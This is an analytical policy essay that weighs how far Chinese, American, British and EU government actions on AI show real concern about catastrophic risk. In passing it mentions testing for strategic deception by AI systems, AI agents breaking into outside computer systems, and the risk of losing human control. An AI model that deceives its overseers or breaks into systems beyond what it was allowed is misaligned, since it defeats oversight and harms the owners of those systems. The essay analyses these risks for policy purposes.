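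China also gains influence by sounding responsible about AI. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework for AI governance and backed a new World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai. In November 2026, China's market regulator counted 78 international AI standards whose development the country had led, according to Global Times' *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*. AI Frontiers noted in 2025 that Chinese leaders kept promoting global governance while leading figures in American AI policy were sceptical of it. American scepticism left China more room to lead, so it had more to gain from sounding responsible.

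However, a government that wanted only this influence would not need to say that AI might escape human control. According to AI Frontiers, China's AI diplomacy increasingly centres on spreading the technology to other countries. Talk of losing control does little to promote it, so Xi's statements about that risk are somewhat better evidence of concern than his general calls for governance.

Instructions to the Party's own officials deserve more weight than speeches to foreigners. In July 2024, the Third Plenum, where Party leaders set out their economic and social plans for the next five years, adopted the goal of creating a system to supervise and regulate AI safety. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) points out that the decision placed this goal among public safety issues such as pandemics but did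 not specify which AI risks were involved. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms. A senior provincial official later wrote in the *People's Daily* that the goal called for research on keeping general-purpose models safe and controllable. The leadership clearly wanted officials to deal with some AI risks, but it is less clear that these included catastrophic ones.

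### Scientists and the safety association

Some Chinese scientists were worried about catastrophic AI risk well before their government said much about it. Singer and colleagues trace the concern to a small group in the late 2010s. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed a 2023 call to pause the largest AI experiments. Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, helped write a 2024 article in *Science* warning of an irreversible loss of human control.

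These warnings have brought the scientists some international prominence, but the group started when there was little prominence to gain, so their sincerity is hard to doubt. It is less clear whether the leadership agrees. Xue chaired the advisory body behind a 2021 government document that called for AI to be "always under human control", and Xi used the same phrase in Shanghai five years later. The experts may have persuaded him, or the phrase may have become a slogan. Xi has at least not punished Yao for his views, and has sent him a public letter of praise.

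After Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, several Chinese groups competed to run an equivalent. Institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in Paris in February 2025, was a coalition, so the government did not have to choose between them.

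Singer and colleagues drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language sources. They conclude that the association's experts appear genuinely concerned, but that the government probably backed the association mainly to take part in global discussions. A government that wasn't concerned about catastrophic AI risk would also want to take part in them.

This motive does not explain the association's focus on catastrophe. France and India had announced their own institutes the month before without discussing whether advanced AI might be hard to control, so China could have joined these discussions with a vaguer purpose. Instead, the association's founding document called for warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". Most likely, the experts wrote the text and officials allowed it. If so, officials were at least comfortable with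 foreigners reading it.

AI Frontiers described the association in 2025 as more a platform for engaging foreigners than a supervisor of Chinese companies. Its website was still running when MIRI consulted it in April 2026, but it is unclear whether the association has acquired the staff and budget it lacked at first. Some member institutions test models, including for whether they would help someone make dangerous chemicals, although Singer and colleagues say the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. One member, an arm of the industry ministry, has little connection to AI, and Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to speak for economic development.

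### What 17 companies promised

In December 2024, an industry alliance within a Chinese research academy published safety commitments by 17 AI companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The commitments closely resembled those that developers from around the world had made at a summit in Seoul earlier that year. In July 2025, the safety association reissued them with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, meaning risks from the most advanced models. Several important companies, including DeepSeek, were absent from this second round.

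No public audit seems to show how far the companies have complied with the December pledge. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though compliance in other countries was also patchy. This is a bad sign for the December pledge, which is very similar, but the finding covers only the Seoul commitments.

The most substantial work came from the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab. In July 2025, the lab and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published a detailed process for managing frontier risks, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. The lab used testing software from Britain's AI safety institute and covered dangers that Chinese researchers had largely neglected, such as strategic deception by AI systems. A government that dismissed these dangers would have had little reason to support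 such work, except to learn what its rivals' models could do or to keep up with foreign research. The cost was small, however, and there is no sign that the results delayed a product.

DeepSeek's absence is also some evidence about the state. Early in 2025, after the success of its R1 model, the company's chief executive met both Xi and Li Qiang. A government that cared much about the pledge could probably have asked him to sign again. It may not have asked, or he may have had a reason for not signing that was unrelated to safety. Either way, the leadership gave DeepSeek a great deal of attention as a source of growth and apparently did not make that attention conditional on the pledge.

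### Mandatory filing and what it tests

According to China Media Project, every AI model must satisfy the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, before it can launch legally in China. A standard that took effect in November 2025 requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. They must also guard against 31 listed risks, the first of which is violating "core socialist values". Sample questions sold as a supplement to the standard treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

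The rules appear to affect chatbots' answers. China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two responses contained praise for the government's work for ethnic minorities instead of programmes, while the third listed some programmes but added government-sponsored initiatives. The filing system was still operating in September 2026, when Shanghai announced two more approved services, according to a headline carried by Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026).

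Beijing is therefore willing to make its own AI companies bear costs for something it values. But a state that feared dissent just as much and had no concern about catastrophe would impose the same costs, so the rule is almost no evidence of such concern. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, agree that control of political content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules. Beijing has had to balance even that aim against growth. The first draft of the 2023 rules on generative AI was more restrictive than the final version, which gave development and security equal emphasis.

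For catastrophic risks, China had no requirement comparable to its filing system. Singer and colleagues found in mid-2025 that the safety association had not yet produced domestic policies of this kind, particularly rigorous safety evaluations of the most advanced Chinese models. The filing system also makes this absence more informative, because China could have added tests to a system it already ran, while a country with no power to hold back a model would first have to create that power.

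Suppose an observer is 40% sure that China is concerned about catastrophic AI risk. The observer also thinks that, among governments with a filing system, half of the concerned ones and 5% of the unconcerned ones would have added tests for catastrophic risk by then. Seeing no such tests should lower the observer's estimate to about 26%. But good tests for catastrophic risk barely exist anywhere, and a concerned government might wait for better ones or worry that testing would slow its companies during a race. If only 20% of concerned governments would have added tests by then, the estimate should fall only to about 36%.

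### The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0

Two bodies under the same internet regulator published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. The non-binding framework covers nearly 30 risks. It warns that terrorists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and recommends excluding sensitive material on these subjects from training data. An appendix lists human control first among its principles for trustworthy AI. The framework also proposes circuit breakers and "one-click control" to stop a system in extreme situations.

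Sheehan and Singer think the framework is mainly meant for domestic readers. The regulator launched it at a Chinese cybersecurity event a week before the annual United Nations meetings, where China instead presented an initiative on spreading AI through the economy. Ten days after the launch, one of the two bodies invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. But the framework also has an official English translation, and it states that the first version was meant partly to promote consensus among governments.

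The framework is probably the best evidence in China's record that its technical advisers believe AI could be catastrophic, because it is a domestic document and gives so much space to catastrophe. Hong Yanqing, a law professor in Beijing who explained the framework for Chinese readers, called the discussion of extreme risks one of its most important changes. The regulator guided the project, so at least one powerful part of the state was willing to endorse that discussion.

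The framework is much weaker evidence that Beijing would put safety ahead of other aims. It warns that criminals could turn open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, into malicious ones. This admission is notable because the government has generally supported Chinese companies that release such models. But the only remedy it offers is to assess more carefully how flaws spread from one model to another. A stronger remedy, such as limits on what companies may release, would have hurt an industry that China is proud of.

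The first version of the framework came out in September 2024, and one of its drafters' first steps was to map the technical standards needed to carry it out. By October 2025, some standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force. Labelling helps the state control information as well as protect the public, and it is technically easier than testing for loss of control, so it is unclear whether it came first for political reasons or because it was easier. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding rules faster than the United States does, but they conclude that China currently gives more weight to development than to risk in both words and practice.

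### "Fearmongering"

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. Two days later, when a reporter asked about it, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. On its own, this answer sounds dismissive of a danger that Xi had described in July.

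But the essay also attacked China. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* reports that Amodei warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world and asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The state-run *Global Times* had already called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for containing the country. A Chinese government concerned about catastrophic AI risk would have rejected those parts as readily as an unconcerned one, so the spokesman's answer is very weak evidence of whether Beijing is concerned.

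Beijing's answer slightly weakens the theory that China warns about AI mainly to slow down its American competitors. A government with that plan might have praised the call for a slowdown and objected only to the chip restrictions. The answer suggests that Beijing was more worried about containment. Beijing also had no American offer to accept, because President Trump had just played down calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

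Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like for Beijing if Washington also restricted China's access to the chips needed for the most advanced AI. The restrictions also make China's motives harder to judge, because slower AI development caused by a chip shortage can look like deliberate restraint.

Other Chinese officials were still discussing AI risks at the time. The head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage them. This is also weak evidence of concern about catastrophe, because his ministry would probably gain powers from such a system and he may have been thinking of spying and unrest.

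### The dialogue with Washington

Later that month, China and the United States held what China's Commerce Ministry called their first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that the same round of talks covered tariff cuts and new councils for trade and investment. During Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

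The two governments described the result slightly differently. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) cites a White House statement that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *Urgent* (2026), the report by China's state news agency Xinhua, used "artificial intelligence". The difference is minor, but it shows that each government chose its words for its own audience.

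The two sides have met for the dialogue at least once, in September. Vice Premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led that meeting, and the next was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN). As of 3 December, no public report seems to have confirmed that the second meeting took place.

The channel's status is even less clear. Both governments confirmed the agreement in September. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, but he did not indicate that it was running. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is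 also unclear which incidents would warrant an alert. There is no public evidence that either government has used the channel.

A Chinese government unconcerned about catastrophic AI risk could easily have agreed to all this. The Chinese and US armed forces already hold regular talks on avoiding accidents at sea, and they met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Governments set up such talks because they fear an unwanted conflict with each other, and an AI channel can serve the same purpose. Beijing may also have accepted the AI talks partly to keep the trade talks going well.

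The choice of He Lifeng makes the signal slightly stronger, since a vice premier can probably commit more of the state than a diplomat or a professor can. Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. China would put itself at a real disadvantage if it shared methods that revealed weaknesses in its own models, but agreeing to discuss testing did not require it to do so.

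### Shenzhen and military AI

Xi and Trump met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". He said this directly to the leader of China's main competitor, not just to a conference audience, but Xinhua then published it. His appeal included no limit, deadline or offer, so it is hardly stronger evidence than his speech in July.

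The more specific claim came from the American side. Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement appears in none of the written statements from the meeting. Bessent's account is weak evidence of what China accepted, because only the US government has described the agreement. He also had a stake in it, since he presented the agreement as an important result of Trump's trip.

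His two phrases also differ in scope. A rule that humans must take part in any military decision involving AI might cover even a ship's automatic missile defences, while a rule limited to major operations would not cover most battlefield uses. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

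China would probably give up some military advantage by accepting a strict version. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, and waiting for human approval would slow those decisions. If China had accepted a precise rule, that would therefore have been fairly good evidence that it feared mistakes by military AI. The terms remain vague, so its commanders do not have to give up anything.

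Xi's agreement with President Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons was public and easier to understand, but it also required less of China. The Party insists on commanding the armed forces itself, so it would be very unlikely to let a machine control its nuclear weapons, whatever it thought about AI catastrophe.

### Disagreements about facts

Two disagreements about this record are easy to settle, and neither affects how strong a signal China sent by signing the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement on AI risk. MIRI dates the safety association to June 2025, but it launched in February; June is when Singer and colleagues published their study of it. MIRI counts 30 signatories to the declaration, while the list given by Singer and colleagues has 28 countries and the European Union, a total of 29.

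A more important question is what Chinese companies mean by "safety". Singer has written that the 17 companies' pledge shows a surprising consensus between Chinese and Western developers on preventing catastrophe. China Media Project replies that ten of those companies also helped to draft the filing standard, which puts political security first, and that they probably understand safety the same way in the pledge. But a company can help write a compulsory test of political content and still worry about biological weapons. Records of which tests the companies run before a release, and what they do when a model fails, would be much better evidence.

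The sceptics and the Carnegie researchers mostly agree on the main facts about policy. Both find that political control has shaped the binding rules, and neither claims that China has slowed its leading companies to reduce catastrophic risk. Singer and colleagues also wrote the AI Frontiers piece, so its similar conclusions should not count as independent support for theirs.

### Disagreements about what kind of state China is

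The larger disagreements are about which trait of the Chinese government the evidence reveals. MIRI argues that China wants to coordinate with other countries. China Media Project argues that Beijing's first priority is political control. Sheehan and Singer see officials taking catastrophic risks more seriously while still putting development first. All three could be right, because a government can believe the risks are serious, rank other goals above reducing them, and still be willing to cooperate.

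They would also disagree about how likely an unconcerned government would be to produce the same record. Suppose two observers start out 40% sure that China is concerned, and both think that 60% of concerned governments would have published something like Framework 2.0. If the first thinks that 30% of unconcerned governments would have done so, the framework should raise that observer's estimate to about 57%. If the second puts the share at 50%, because regulators everywhere produce long lists of risks, that observer's estimate should rise only to about 44%.

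Chinese scholars tend to blame mistrust for the lack of stronger measures. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's security research centre, argued in April 2025 that the United States and China should rebuild trust to address existential risks from AI. Xue said a year later that existing international agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be. If mistrust is the cause, Beijing may be worried and still refuse to hold back its companies, because it expects Washington to take advantage. An unconcerned government would also refuse, and might give the same reason. The scholars' account is plausible, but it can't be tested, because neither country has offered the other binding limits.

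China's political system may also give its leaders their own reason to fear powerful AI. Sheehan and Singer observe that an AI system that escaped human control would also escape the Party's control. Beijing's determination to control AI output, which China Media Project uses as evidence that its concern is insincere, therefore makes it more plausible that Beijing fears AI that nobody controls. It is less certain that this fear would lead Beijing to hold back its own AI development. If Beijing trusts its regulators to keep Chinese models under control, it may worry mainly about American ones.

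## The same tests applied to the United States, Britain and the European Union

The records of other governments give a rough idea of how unusual China's acts are. These records also matter in themselves, because Beijing and Washington each have to decide whether to believe the other.

### The Bletchley Declaration

In November 2023, Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The 28 countries that took part and the European Union all signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories included China, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Rwanda.

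This is a clear case of pooling, because the declaration set no limits on anyone's AI and refusing to sign would have made a government look reckless. Most countries missing from the list had not been invited, so their absence was not a sign of indifference.

The signatories soon adopted different policies. The EU passed a binding law on advanced AI, and Britain funded an institute to test advanced models. In January 2025, President Trump ordered officials to end his predecessor's measures to regulate such models (Klare 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*), and he could do so without withdrawing the American signature.

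Refusing to sign a declaration can be more informative than signing one, but the reasons matter, because governments with quite different views of the danger can refuse the same text. In February 2025, Britain and the United States both declined to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris. Vice President Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech there, while the British government complained that the text did too little on national security.

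The wording of these texts has also changed. MeriTalk, an American outlet that covers government technology, contrasts Bletchley's focus on safety with the New Delhi Declaration of 2026, which stresses "industry-led voluntary measures" and is closer to the Trump administration's position. If the hosts want every major power to sign, they can't ask for more than the least willing one will accept. The change is therefore better evidence of American views than of the other signatories' views.

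### Trump's statements and the voluntary accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to put controls on their models, have an internal team and an outside auditor check them, and assign oversight to a board committee. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems in unintended ways. The last of these is close to loss of control, a risk that few government texts address so specifically.

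As a signal from the American government, though, the accord is close to cheap talk. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The accord's text says only that turning the steps into law over time may make sense. The companies pay for the controls, and the government makes almost no promises that it could later break. There is no common auditor or testing method, so a company could choose an auditor it expected to be lenient.

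The accord became a little more specific on 3 December, when officials and the companies agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies are to hire an auditor by 31 December and aim for a board committee to meet by 31 January 2027. Outsiders should be able to tell in January whether each company has an auditor, but there is no known penalty for missing the auditor deadline.

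An unconcerned government would probably have signed the accord too. AI agents had recently broken into outside computer systems, and a voluntary accord was an easy way to respond to public alarm. Hours before announcing it, Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology and that "we're leading by a lot", according to the Associated Press' first report on the accord (2026).

He struck a similar balance at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* quotes him as saying that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump sees AI as an engine of the stock market, which gives him a reason to sound calm. By the logic of Crawford and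 Sobel's model, his mention of "bad elements" is therefore slightly better evidence of belief than the same words from a leader who gains by sounding worried, although the phrase could mean almost anything.

Trump's remarks show much more clearly how he ranks the risk. In September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He says much the same to Americans, and most of his policy fits it, which makes it less likely to be a bargaining position. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in Shenzhen that the lack of global governance was an "enormous risk". His warning is also weak evidence, because Canada is not leading the race and would give up less under global limits.

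### Two models that Washington withdrew

The administration's conduct in June 2026 was more cautious than its speeches. On 2 June, Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary system to give the government early access to the most capable models. The White House stressed in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that the order did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the company had to suspend access to them.

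The department lifted the controls less than three weeks later. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request.

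There is no known case of Britain, the EU or China forcing one of its own leading companies to withdraw a model because of what it could do. The American government put a national champion at a real disadvantage during a race, so its action deserves more weight than the accord. But at least two explanations for that action don't involve concern about catastrophe.

Rivalry is one possible motive. Officials feared that Chinese or Russian military and intelligence services would exploit the models, and any government might want to keep a powerful hacking tool from its enemies. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites CNBC reporting that Washington opposed sharing Mythos with foreign governments because it wanted to stay dominant, and that the EU had to ask for American permission to gain access. A government worried mainly about widespread damage would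 have had more reason to help its allies find weaknesses in their own systems.

The other possible motive is a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had been fighting the company since February, when it tried to keep its Claude models out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this history leaves little reason to trust the administration's motives, though it accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate. The think tank is a critic of Trump, and its own account of GPT-5.6 weakens the grudge theory, because OpenAI was on better terms with the Pentagon and still had to delay a full release.

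Suppose that half of concerned governments would have restricted these models, and that 30% of unconcerned ones would have done so for security or political reasons. An observer who was 40% sure that the United States was concerned should become about 53% sure. The restrictions would have been stronger evidence if they had lasted longer, or if the government had imposed them because a model was hard to control. The June order instead identifies the most capable models through a classified test of their cyber abilities.

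Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the administration finished its framework for these models in August but kept it private. Because outsiders haven't seen the rules, they can't give the administration credit for them.

### Chip controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In November 2026, it added licence requirements for chips going to data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) says the rule also requires licences for most sales of these chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The rule could close an important gap, since computing rented abroad could make up a quarter of China's total AI computing capacity by the end of 2026, according to an estimate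 cited in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

These controls cost American chip companies sales and create friction with other countries, so Washington gives up more by imposing them than by anything it has said about AI risk. However, an unconcerned state in a race would be at least as willing to accept those losses. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) says the export bans aim to keep an edge over China. The November rule also followed reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling, and it came on the day Trump left to meet Xi. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that he often takes such steps before their meetings.

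Rivalry and trade also explain the administration's other chip decisions better than fear of AI does. In May 2025, it dropped a Biden-era rule that would have limited chip sales to many more countries, saying it would have "stifled American innovation", according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The administration still lets China buy Nvidia's H200, a less advanced chip, under licence. None of these controls limits how much computing American developers can use.

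Chip controls could still reduce the risk of catastrophe. If they gave the United States a longer lead, it could slow down and test its models more carefully without falling behind. Using the lead this way would be much better evidence of concern than the controls themselves. So far, Trump has treated the lead as something to protect. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent's argument reflects fear of a rival's AI, which gives a government little reason to slow its own development.

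### Other parts of the American state

Not every American institution shares the White House's position. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the largest models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Trump, by contrast, ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws and barred states with "onerous" ones from some broadband funding, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

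Congress may become more important in January, when Democrats take control of both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote. Some of them were probably concerned about electricity bills rather than catastrophic risk.

A bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. The original version would have barred states from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed allowing stricter state laws. Passing a strong version over Trump's objections would be good evidence of concern among legislators, but the executive branch would still have to enforce the law.

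### Britain's institute and its missing bill

Britain's main investment is its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of human control. The government put £100 million into the taskforce that became the institute in 2023, and the institute's annual budget had reached about £66 million by 2025. The money already spent is a sunk cost, while the annual budget is a weak instalment cost because ministers can cut it.

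The budget is about £1 in every £20,000 of British public spending, but large compared with what other governments have spent. In 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the equivalent American institute, and China's safety association started without a budget of its own. Britain's spending therefore distinguishes it from other states much better than its signing of the Bletchley Declaration does.

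Britain might have paid for the institute even if it were unconcerned about catastrophic risk. The institute gives the country early access to models from leading AI companies, few of which are British, and a prominent role in international talks. It also helps with ordinary security, and in February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" and gave it more work on crime. These motives are a weaker explanation for its research on keeping AI under human control, which addresses catastrophic risk directly. That research includes a fund for outside researchers, launched in July 2025, but the fund is small, at about £15 million.

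Britain has been less willing to make rules. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the companies developing the most powerful models, but the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill. The promise had no deadline for ministers to miss, and the delay has done them little visible political harm.

A law would impose few costs on purely British companies, because Google owns DeepMind, the leading developer based in Britain. Judged by those costs alone, a government concerned about the risk should have found it fairly easy to pass one. But a law might also drive away American investment or anger Washington, and either fear could stop a government that took the risk seriously. The institute is good evidence that the British government believes the risk is real. The lack of a bill suggests that ministers rank the risk below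 good relations with American companies and Washington, at least for now.

### Which European duties concern catastrophe

The European Union has the strongest law. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The law presumes that these duties apply to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Under an official code of practice, developers should consider loss of control, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

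These duties are clearly aimed at catastrophic risk, and an EU that wasn't concerned about it would have had less reason to include them. However, most of the companies they burden are American. In late 2023, when the rules also threatened to burden European companies, France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation instead of binding rules on such models. At the time, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were trying to catch up with American rivals. The binding duties survived, but the dispute suggests that the EU would be less willing to restrain a leading AI company if it were European.

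The EU has since loosened another part of the Act. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before most duties on "high-risk" systems were due to begin. It delayed the duties for uses such as hiring, credit and policing by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts by a year, to August 2028.

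The EU seems to have suffered very little for this. It changed the law through its normal procedure, so nobody could penalise it for a breach. Companies gained time, while the job applicants and borrowers whom the duties would have protected had no easy way to punish the Commission. Companies that had prepared early lost some of their advantage, but the EU itself did not bear that loss. The main obstacle was that the European Parliament and the member governments had to agree. A British minister is less constrained and can delay a bill simply by not introducing it.

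The postponement is weak evidence about concern over catastrophic risk, because the delayed duties mainly protect people's rights and the safety of ordinary products. Legislators kept the duties on the most capable models in force when they amended the law. A government that cared only about relieving business could have postponed those too. The Omnibus is better evidence that companies can get European deadlines postponed by complaining.

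Enforcement will be a harder test. Trump has threatened tariffs over European digital rules, so fining a large American developer could be expensive for Europe. If the Commission fined one for skipping a test for biological weapons risk and accepted the retaliation, that would be much stronger evidence of concern than passing the law. If it ignored a clear breach, observers should doubt that the fines would restrain anyone.

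### Comparing the four governments

The last column of the table is a judgement about how well each act separates concerned governments from unconcerned ones.

| Act | United States | Britain | European Union | China | How well it separates them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the Bletchley Declaration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Backed voluntary company commitments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly at all |
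| Paid for a large state body to test for catastrophic risks | A smaller one | Yes | A smaller one | No known case | Moderately |
| Passed binding national or EU-wide duties on catastrophic risks | No | No | Yes | No known case | Well, but less so if foreign companies pay |
| Made a leading domestic company withdraw a model because of its abilities | Yes, for less than three weeks | No known case | No known case | No known case | Well, unless rivalry explains it |

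The American and Chinese governments agreed to the same dialogue and incident channel, so their agreement can't show which of them is more concerned.

The more informative acts differ between governments, perhaps as much because the governments have different things to lose as because some are more worried than others. The EU regulates an industry that is mostly foreign, Britain pays for expertise that gives it influence, and the United States restricted models that it feared its enemies would use. Each has avoided the steps that would harm its own interests most. A long delay to the best American models, or a European fine that led to tariffs, would therefore be better evidence of how worried these governments are than another act of the kind each already favours.

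Comparing similar acts also helps expose double standards. The White House accord and the pledge by 17 Chinese companies are both voluntary, and the companies bear the cost of both. The accord is somewhat easier to check because it has dates and outside auditors, but that difference is too small to justify calling the accord progress and the Chinese pledge theatre.

The comparison also makes China's lack of mandatory tests for catastrophic risk weaker evidence of indifference. Of the four governments, only the EU has binding duties of this kind, even though Britain has spent years studying the same dangers. A concerned government may therefore quite often go without such tests, though China's existing filing system still counts against it.
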